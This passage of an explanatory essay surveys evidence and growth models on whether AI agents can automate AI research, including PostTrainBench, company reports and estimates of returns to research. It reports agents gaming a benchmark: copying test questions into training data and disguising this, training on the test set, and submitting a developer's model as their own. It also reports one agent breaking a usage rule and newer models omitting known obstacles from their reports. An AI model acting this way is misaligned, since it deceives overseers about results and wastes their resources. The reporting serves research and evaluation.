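| Time for a test a thousandth of that size | About 3 years | Under 3 hours on all the chips |
| Two-hour runs at GPT-2's level in 90 days | About 1,070 | About 13 million |
| Best model to start from | An open one | The company's own |
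| Knowledge | Published | Published and private, with experienced colleagues to ask |

The server would be enough for a lot of research. The system could run over 1,000 small experiments in three months, look for changes whose advantage grows with size, and publish the results. It could also turn a modest open model into a specialist in a field such as competition mathematics.

The server is too slow to pre-train a competitive general model. Even repeating Chinchilla's 2022 training run would take it almost six years. If the system had its own weights, it could in principle continue training them from where its developers stopped. But training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, so a large model probably would not fit on the server during training.

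With the company's resources, the same system could test a new recipe at a thousandth of full size in an afternoon, try the best ones at a tenth, and then train a successor. It would also have a recipe that already works, records of what failed, and people who know the machines. It would have a good chance of producing a more capable general model, because the company's human researchers have done so repeatedly with similar resources. If those researchers were already waiting for chips before the system arrived, the new model might be ready only slightly sooner than without it.

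## What AI systems have achieved in building AI

Nobody has yet shown a system that matches a top AI researcher at all desk work, so nobody can test directly whether one could build a more capable AI. But current systems already do part of the work of building AI, and researchers have measured how well they do it. Most are agents, meaning language models connected to software that lets them run commands, search the web and work for hours without human input. They do best when a computer can score each attempt quickly, and much worse when the task requires deciding what is worth trying.

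### Post-training a small model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do post-training on their own. Each agent had ten hours, a single data-centre chip and an internet connection to improve a base model, with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on one test. The agent had to find its own training data and write its own code. It could use any method except training on the test's questions, altering the scoring software or handing in a different model.

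The researchers used four base models and seven tests, which makes 28 combinations. The tests cover school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming, science, health advice, creative writing and function calling, in which a model has to write a correctly formed instruction to another program. To combine the scores, Rank and colleagues gave each test a weight of

w = 1 / (official score − base score)

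and then scaled the weights to add up to 1. The official score comes from the versions of the same models that their developers post-trained and released. A test on which official post-training gained little therefore counts for more. By this formula, competition mathematics makes up about 23% of the total and function calling only about 7%.

| Who did the post-training | Weighted score |
|---|---|
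| Nobody | 7.5% |
| Nobody, but the prompt includes a few worked examples | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| The models' own developers | 51.1% |

The best agent closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the official ones. This figure overstates what the models learned, because a few worked examples in the prompt closed 24% of the gap without any training. Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format. One scored 8.5% on the four-choice science test, where guessing would score about 25%. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions, but think getting near 50% will probably take harder techniques, such as distillation or reinforcement learning.

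The agents' versions of the models sometimes beat the developers' own versions on single tests. One agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version, and another raised SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for its developer's version. The agents had far less computing time, since official post-training can take thousands of chip-hours and they had ten. But they also had an easier task, because each agent had to pass only one test and could let everything else get worse, while the developers wanted a model that could chat, reason, write code and behave safely in several languages.

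In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to program. The agent found that the model scored zero on the test, searched the web for programming exercises, and wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, ran out of time after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a second run, and traced an error to a missing file, after which the model scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained the model once more, and it scored 37.3%. The task took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's model, plus chip rental.

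This is competent engineering, including recovery from a bad decision, but neither this agent nor the others had new ideas about how to train a model. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples of good answers. Only the agents based on Claude used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage and with the method DeepSeek used for R1. Otherwise the agents worked on choosing data and adjusting settings, and many stopped well before the ten hours were up.

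The software around the model also mattered a lot. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own agent software and 7.7% with an open-source alternative, barely better than leaving the base models alone. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (November 2026) lists several later systems that raised PostTrainBench results by organising the agent's work better, for example by keeping a record of which data helped. The paper's own method is to generate many post-training tasks so that developers can train a model to do them well. If this works, developers will be able to improve a model's post-training ability as they do its other skills, by having it practise on tasks whose results are checked.

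Newer models have done much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which proposes another way to organise post-training agents, includes results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on one of the small base models:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 15.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| School arithmetic | 75.0% | 51.5% | 82.2% |
| Programming | 56.1% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
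| Science | 30.5% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Function calling | 93.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
| Health advice | 27.5% | 32.6% | 29.6% |
| Creative writing | 13.6% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| Weighted score | 36.5% | 30.8% | 44.8% |

The untrained model scored 4.5%, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap. This isn't directly comparable with the 36% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is an average over four base models. Still, agents that did little more than fix answer formatting a few months earlier now come fairly close to a professional team on several tests, one test at a time. They remain far behind in competition mathematics, where the base model has to learn to reason as well as format its answers.

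Even a perfect score would not show whether a human-level AI could build a more capable one, because the agents are among the most capable models in the world and the models they train are tiny by comparison. No agent produced a model close to its own level of capability.

### Agents that cheat

Some agents raised their scores without improving the model. Rank and colleagues used a language model to inspect each run for cheating, and gave any flagged run the base model's score. In one group of runs, the inspection produced 23 flags against five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best overall score, received 12 of them in 84 runs. It copied test questions into its training data, and in one case renamed the functions in them, which made the copying harder to spot. MiniMax M2.5 trained its model on all 448 questions of the science test, repeated ten times. Kimi K2.5, after failing several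 times to train a model, submitted the developer's official version instead.

Another case looks more like forgetting. After two and a half hours, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that the rules did not allow it to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. Four and a half hours later, after several failures, it generated data with the service. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text available to the model.

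These counts are approximate because the inspecting model can make mistakes. But they show a practical weakness in the argument that a builder can test its successor and keep whatever scores higher. This works only if the builder tests honestly. If an agent copies the test into the training data, the score goes up but the successor is no better, and a long chain of these false improvements could waste a great deal of compute before anyone noticed.

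### Making training code faster

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model. By Anthropic's own measurements, its best model made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

The size of a speed-up, such as the factor of 52, depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Companies have already spent years tuning the code that trains their leading models, so it leaves less room. AlphaEvolve's best-known contribution to Gemini's training, for example, saved 1% of the total time. The 52-fold speed-up is better evidence of the models' programming skill, which improved greatly in eleven months, than of how much sooner the next model will arrive.

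A harder version of this task starts from code that people have already improved. Public contests to train a model like GPT-2 as fast as possible supply such code, and researchers can ask an agent to rediscover the contestants' improvements. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the best agents, even with hints, recovered only 46% of the speed-up people had achieved. OpenAI now tests its models on a similar task, and its newest model did much better than earlier ones. Many solutions to the task have been published, however, so a good result may partly reflect the model's exposure to them.

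### Research with a number to improve

Speeding up a program takes skill but seldom a new theory. In April 2026 Anthropic tried something closer to research, with a problem that matters to any builder less capable than its product. Suppose a weak model labels some training examples, with mistakes, and engineers train a stronger model on those labels. The stronger model might learn to repeat the mistakes, or it might work out what the weak model was trying to teach and do better than its teacher. Researchers call the second outcome weak-to-strong generalisation and measure it by the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovers:

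recovered gap = (result − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

The ceiling is the stronger model's score after training on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the result is 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Anthropic reported that two of its researchers spent seven days on existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings for about 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The copies did better than the people on this problem, but they also had much more working time than two people have in a week.

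The best method the copies found in their experiments on small models worked well on new mathematics problems and less well on programming. Anthropic then tried it on one of its commercial models, using its ordinary training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. The problem of predicting large training runs from small ones, discussed earlier, applies to the copies as much as it does to people.

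People had also done important work before the copies started. They had chosen a problem that mattered, found a way to turn it into a number, and made sure that an agent could measure that number in a short experiment. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures, in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Known failures also suit agents because researchers can count how often they occur before and after a change, so an agent can try one remedy after another. Anthropic designed both projects and reported the results itself.

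### Research that people have to judge

Much AI research starts without such a number. A researcher has a question and must decide what would count as an answer, which experiments would be convincing, and whether the result is interesting enough to pursue. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

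Two papers are a very small sample, and the original researchers may prefer their own approach. But few people are better placed to notice when a paper with working code and tidy charts has missed the point of the question. The result suggests that judgment had replaced engineering as the main obstacle.

The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners, proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes a paper about them. Its developers described it in *Nature* in March 2026. In the best-known test, they chose three of its papers and, with the organisers' consent, submitted them to a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

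The two results are compatible because the standards were very different. Workshops accept a larger share of papers than the main conferences, and people had already picked the three most promising papers. Workshop reviewers ask whether a paper makes a reasonable small contribution, while Kirgis and colleagues asked people who had studied the same question for months whether the agents had answered it. An AI that could write many acceptable workshop papers would be useful to a company, but the company would still need someone to find the few ideas that make the next model better.

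### Agents at work inside AI companies

The most relevant evidence comes from AI companies, because only they use agents to build the most capable models. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. The companies also have reasons to exaggerate their progress, since investors like to see it, and to understate it, since governments might respond with new rules.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, which could inflate the estimate if models give other models too much credit. The estimate also measures Claude's share of the work rather than its share of the progress. If Claude led a quarter of the projects but people kept the most important ones, removing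 Claude would slow the company by much less than a quarter.

In the same month, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it now had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to train or release a model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, and that agents rarely did high-level planning.

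"Intern" is a reasonable but imperfect description of these agents. They differ from a trained researcher mainly in needing someone else to define the job. But an intern usually needs help with jobs of any size, while these agents can already do some jobs that take an experienced person days.

A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed in November. It estimates how often agents completed research tasks without help:

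| Type of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours, March | 23% |
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours, October | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours, March | 13% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours, October | 35% |
| Watching over training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Starting training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
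| Writing code for the software that runs models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and training environments come from a Russian news report on the same document, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. OpenAI warns that part of the rise could come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. If researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more of that work, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. Researchers may also start to trust agents with harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

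A 46% success rate is more useful when failures are easy to detect. Suppose a project needs five such tasks in a row, and each attempt at a task has an independent 46% chance of success. An agent working without help has about a 2% chance (0.46⁵) of completing all five. But if a good automatic test or an attentive colleague can reliably tell it at once whether a task has succeeded, the agent can repeat each task until it works, and will need about 11 attempts in total on average (5 ÷ 0.46). This may be why OpenAI's researchers use agents so heavily despite the failures.

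Between May and October, the average OpenAI researcher's use of agents rose from about half an agent-workday per day to 5.7, where an agent-workday is eight hours of continuous work by an agent. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. These figures include time agents spend going in the wrong direction, which can last for hours.

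### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI also rates how much each new model could help to build others. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* has a "High" level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches this level if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with the help they had in 2024. A higher level, "Critical", covers fully automated AI research. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) placed all three GPT-5.6 models below High.

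That changed on 17 November, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the card, as quoted by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets the High threshold. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same ratings.

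OpenAI used five tests. In one, the model has to use the code and records from a real OpenAI experiment to find out why it failed. In another, it has to write a faster program for one calculation on an OpenAI chip. The others are the contest to train a small model quickly, a shorter form of PostTrainBench, and a set of competitions in which the model trains a predictor and OpenAI compares its results with reference solutions. Mowshowitz describes the gain in the training contest as a huge jump. He doubts that the five tests give a full picture, but thinks they are good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

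Infobae, in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), reports a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers to choose between the newest internal model and a mid-career human engineer equipped with a 2024 model. Of the 28 researchers, 27 preferred the newest model. The question closely follows OpenAI's definition of High, so the result is quite direct evidence for that rating, although it measures researchers' preferences rather than what they achieve.

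All five tests have answers that a computer can check, or a known fault for the model to find. None of them measures whether the model can decide what OpenAI should work on next. A High rating therefore means that a model is a very good assistant, and a model could earn it and still fail in the ways that Kirgis and colleagues found. The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when they described their work. This would matter in a researcher, because hiding the problems with an experiment can waste more of a laboratory's time than failing openly.

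### Whose ideas went into the new models

OpenAI asked the researchers behind two of its leading models where the main ideas had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea, and the models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the pre-training researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models, according to Infobae.

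An OpenAI model helped design a later OpenAI model and, if the researchers are right, contributed something they had not thought of. The evidence is the recollections of a few employees, and it is often hard to say who had an idea first in a long conversation. Still, these recollections are the closest thing available to a direct observation of an AI helping to invent a better one.

OpenAI's researchers still considered themselves better than AI agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that people have to review closely before running it at full scale. One researcher said they had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last long.

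*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), found that several leading companies say AI writes most of their new code. It also found that no publicly known system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. OpenAI has said of its own work that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

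### Whether progress has become faster

Agents now do so much of the work that better models might be expected to appear sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic looked for such a speed-up in its own progress and found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace. This finding does not rule out a smaller speed-up, such as 50%, which would still be very important over several years.

OpenAI estimates that its leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, which is a small difference compared with an elevenfold rise in the use of agents. The estimates also cover different periods and use different versions of the index, so even that difference could be due to how progress was measured.

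Ramez Naam, who used Intel as his example of slow self-improvement, questioned in September whether an intelligence explosion was happening, partly because he read OpenAI's data on real research tasks as showing no improvement. OpenAI's November figures show a clear rise between March and October, so that part of his case now looks weaker, unless the rise comes mostly from changes in which tasks researchers give to AI. The new figures do less to answer his broader doubt, because completing more tasks does not guarantee better models.

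There are several possible reasons for the difference between activity and progress. Agents may save time mainly on work that was never the bottleneck. Experiments also need chips. Help Net Security reports that each OpenAI experimenter ran a record number of experiments in August, but OpenAI had also obtained more compute, so the record wasn't due to agents alone. Part of the difference may also come from the delay between using agents and releasing the models they help build. Agents that researchers began to use heavily in the summer contributed little to a model released in September, and the effect of October's agents will only show in later models.

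OpenAI surveyed 101 of its researchers on what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Taken literally, the first figure means that they value 60 people with agents as much as 100 without, a gain of about 67% per person. The two figures also suggest that they find compute harder to replace than colleagues. But the trade was hypothetical, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

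A company could measure the effect better by choosing some projects at random, doing them without agents for a few months, and comparing their progress with that of other projects, though it would have to accept slower work on the chosen ones. Without such experiments, outsiders have little evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that companies publish no systematic figures on how much research they have automated, how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of each new model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. OpenAI's November report partly covers the last of these, for one company.

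### Which premises the results affect

These results bear most directly on the premise that a human-level system can do the intellectual work of building AI. Unless the system matches the whole field, that premise depends on which parts of the work it can do. In rough order, agents learned to write and repair code, then to improve scores on metrics people had chosen, and they are only beginning to contribute ideas. A system could therefore do most of the hours of work in AI research and still depend on people for the choices that determine whether the work is useful.

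These results also weaken the sceptic's premise that a human-level AI would have no relevant advantage over a person. OpenAI's researchers already direct several agents at once, and nine copies of Claude outperformed two people on a research problem within days. Cheap extra labour is an advantage even before any single copy matches a top researcher. So far, though, it has increased activity much more than progress, as one would expect if compute or good judgment is scarce.

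GPT-6.2 Astra gives some support to the premise that current methods can be carried further. People and earlier models built it together, and it is better than its predecessor at several AI research tasks. But the people did the part of the work that agents do worst. In PostTrainBench, agents worked without people and built models far weaker than themselves. The original claim requires an AI to build a more capable AI without human direction, and no published result shows this.

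## Whether one improvement would lead to the next

Suppose an AI builds a more capable successor without human direction. The successor is better at AI research, so it may be able to build something better still. But its job is harder, because its predecessor has already made the easiest improvements.

Suppose each new AI is 30% more productive at research than the last. If each improvement takes 10% more research than the one before, it takes about 15% less time (1.1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.85), so progress speeds up. If each improvement takes 50% more research, it takes about 15% more time (1.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.15), so progress slows down, even though each AI still builds a better one.

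### The standard growth model

Economists describe this contest with an equation that they first used for technology in general. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β determines how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

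(1/A) · dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed research staff, E stays the same and growth slows as A rises. If β is 1, for example, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the last.

Full automation changes this because the software then supplies the labour. If a company makes its AI researchers twice as cheap to run, it can run twice as many on the same chips. E is therefore proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

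A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, is above 1. It is steady if r equals 1 and slows if r is below 1.

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages from three areas of AI research. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress:

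| Doubling of software quality | Time it takes | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 10.5 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 14.0 months |
| Seventh | 0.9 months | 16.0 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 17.2 months |

After about 17 months, the software would be 512 times better, and progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

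Suppose that λ is only 0.81, which makes r about 0.8. Each doubling then takes 15% longer than the last, and nine doublings take a little over six years. That is slower than today's pace, which would produce nine doublings in about 40 months, but it is still a large improvement. An r below 1 rules out lasting acceleration, but an AI can still build a more capable successor.

The value of r also doesn't determine how fast growth accelerates. If λ and β were both half as large as in the main example, r would be the same, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times faster. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it means doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. Many economists assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way.

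If A measures efficiency, the model describes a growing number of AI researchers who may be no more capable than the first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. To include gains in ability, Chan and colleagues assume that these gains raise the effective number of researchers in proportion to A, which they admit is questionable.

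### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from past progress. When software improves at a steady rate, E^λ / A^β stays constant, so λ times the growth rate of E must equal β times the growth rate of A. It follows that

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

If research labour doubles while software becomes four times better, for instance, r is 2. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects published estimates, including work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues:

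| Area of progress | Estimate by | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cost of running AI | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it.

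The true value could well be lower. Companies used far more compute each year while improving their software, and some software improvements help much more at large scale. Attributing all the progress to researchers therefore gives an estimate that is too high for a period in which compute stays fixed.

Other omissions lower the estimates. Most estimates measure pre-training and leave out post-training and better tools. They also treat one brilliant researcher as equivalent to some number of mediocre ones, so they may undervalue gains in ability.

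Research labour is also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill used the number of different authors who had published in each area. If this number doubled while software became four times better, r would be 2. But if people from neighbouring fields had also contributed, so that total effort quadrupled, r would be only 1. The author count could also overstate the growth in effort, which would make the estimate of r too low.

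Even a perfect estimate of past returns might not apply to an automated laboratory. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year. They also expect r to fall below 1 as software approaches the limits of computation, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

### When ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that research productivity had fallen in many fields, including agriculture and medicine. To keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

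The chip figures imply a high r, although people often cite them as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Over about 43 years, transistor density doubled roughly 21 times, while research effort increased about 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Ideas did become harder to find, but each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of density, so r was about 5. Chips didn't improve explosively, because better chips did not supply the industry with proportionally more researchers.

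An r of 5 for chips doesn't apply directly to AI software because, as Chan and colleagues note, Bloom's team counted spending on equipment as well as labour. If an AI company gained more researchers but no more chips, its returns would be lower.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. He could accept that an AI might build one better successor, but he argues that the larger claim is extraordinary and that its defenders have not provided the strong evidence it needs. He uses the evidence about ideas to argue that returns will diminish, and he expects bottlenecks and physical limits to slow growth too. He also observes that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest, steady gains in performance, as in computer chess.

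Thorstad is right to ask for strong evidence, and the estimates of r provide little, since they range from well below 1 to well above 1. His chess example is less convincing, because whether the gains look steady depends on the scale. Ord points out that Elo ratings are logarithms of playing strength. A program that gains 200 points a year improves steadily in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent roughly triple every year. Nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence.

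### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

Chan's example assumes that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli instead considers the period when people still do part of it. He treats AI research as many different tasks, all of which a laboratory needs, and distinguishes progress in "capability", the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in "efficiency", the amount of work it does on the tasks it can do with a given amount of compute.

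Greater efficiency alone can speed up research only so much while some tasks still require people. Suppose AI does 90% of the work at almost no cost, and every project needs the various tasks in fixed proportions. The whole staff can then spend its time on the remaining 10%, which makes research at most ten times as fast. Making the AI cheaper doesn't raise this limit unless it can also take over more tasks. The limit is higher if a laboratory can partly replace one task with another.

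Teaching an AI to do more tasks isn't enough to keep progress accelerating. If a company's chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers and it employs another 1,000 people, its total output can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers. Teaching the AI new tasks only spreads the same chips over more kinds of work. For progress to keep accelerating with fixed staff and compute, the AI must take over more tasks and also use less compute for the same work, and both must happen fast enough.

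To see whether they do, Tadepalli compares each kind of progress with the growth of research labour. He estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading companies grows about 2.4 times. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

This is barely above the 1 that acceleration requires.

Measuring capability is harder because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. From the lengths of METR's 96 tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work it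 couldn't do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above 1.

He then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges:

| Result | Share of the calculations |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of progress are fast enough | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither is fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the tighter limit, which held in 80% of the calculations. The growth rate of efficiency accounts for nearly half of the uncertainty about the outcome, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

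The estimate for capability probably deserves less confidence than its size suggests. It assumes that a task is harder for AI if it takes a person longer. But an experienced researcher may need only five minutes to see that a project isn't worth doing, and agents are still bad at judgments of this kind. The time horizon could therefore rise even if AI isn't learning to do a small but essential set of tasks. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could delay research even if both kinds of progress were fast enough.

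### How long each generation takes

If the doublings in Chan's example continued forever, they would take a total of 4.5 / (1 − 0.76) = 18.75 months, at which point software quality would be infinite. Mathematicians call this a vertical asymptote, or singularity. Nobody expects infinite quality in reality. The calculation treats improvement as continuous, as though every small gain immediately helped to produce the next, but engineers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute.

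Ord studies what happens when improvement comes in separate steps. Let Tₙ be the time that the nth generation takes. A finite number of generations, each with a finite improvement, can never add up to an infinite one. To reach a singularity, infinitely many generations must therefore fit into a finite time, so

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

must have a finite total. The total is finite if each generation takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's argument. If they are 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit, even though the generations keep getting shorter. So the time per generation has to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough. Ord thinks this is very unlikely, since every method of improvement probably has some minimum time. A new way of manufacturing chips can take decades and a better way of pre-training can take months. An AI can redesign the software around a model in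 seconds, but this improves only a small part of the whole system.

Growth can still be very fast if each generation takes a minimum time. Suppose each generation takes three months and raises A to A + A². Starting from 2, A grows to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and exceeds 3 million after a year. A would always remain finite, but that would make little practical difference to people living at the time.

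Ord considers a less extreme scenario more plausible. As AI takes over research, each generation of AI would take less time to develop, and growth would accelerate. Once that time reached its minimum, growth might continue at a fast but constant percentage rate, then level off as the remaining improvements ran out. An observer who saw monthly growth rise from 10% to 20% to 30% could not tell from this alone where growth would end.

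Ord's result corrects the mathematics of the most extreme forecasts, but it has little bearing on whether one AI could build a better one. Even if each generation took at least a month, a company could still produce a dozen successors in a year.

### Where the threshold lies

It is tempting to imagine a level of intelligence above which an AI starts to improve itself faster and faster. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* places the threshold in the research system instead. The physicist's notion of criticality in the title works much like the reproduction number of a disease, which is the number of people each patient infects. For AI research, the corresponding number is

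R = (potential gain × share passed on) / increase in difficulty

A small improvement in AI could speed up later research. Only part of that potential gain reaches the next system, because people have to check results, find chips for tests and decide what to use. The improvement also makes further progress harder. R compares the gain that reaches the next system with this added difficulty. If R is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade.

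Suppose an improvement could make research 3% more productive, but the company realizes only half of that gain, while further progress becomes 2% harder. R is then 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. If the company speeds up its testing enough to realize 80% of the gain, R rises to 2.4 / 2 = 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1, even though the AI is no more intelligent than before.

Several companies can also reach the threshold of 1 together when each would fall short alone. For example, if an improvement has an effect of 0.7 in the company that made it and 0.4 in a rival, the combined figure for two such companies that learn from each other equally is 1.1.

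In the paper's model, extra compute or staff can speed up progress without changing R, so fast progress doesn't prove that AI has started to drive its own improvement. A system just above the threshold may also look ordinary for some time. At an R of 1.2, the effect of an improvement grows by at most 20% per cycle, however much a company spends, so its growth over time depends heavily on how long each cycle takes.

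In the paper's scenarios, going from artificial general intelligence to a much more capable system takes 72 years without feedback, about 53 years with feedback too weak to reach the threshold, and less than six months with very strong feedback. These figures depend on invented values and are not forecasts, but they show that feedback can save many years without crossing the threshold. In the scenarios that cross it, R eventually falls below 1 again because the model assumes a fixed limit to what current methods can achieve. A new method could raise that limit and start another period of acceleration.

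Nobody has measured R in a real company, but economists have made a back-of-the-envelope estimate of something similar. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more human researchers or training compute. The economists multiply the effects around each feedback loop. For example, if AI that is 1% better raised research output by 0.5%, and 1% more research output improved the next AI by 0.8%, the original 1% improvement would lead to a further improvement of only 0.4%. Their estimate suggests that the real loops are currently too weak to sustain acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

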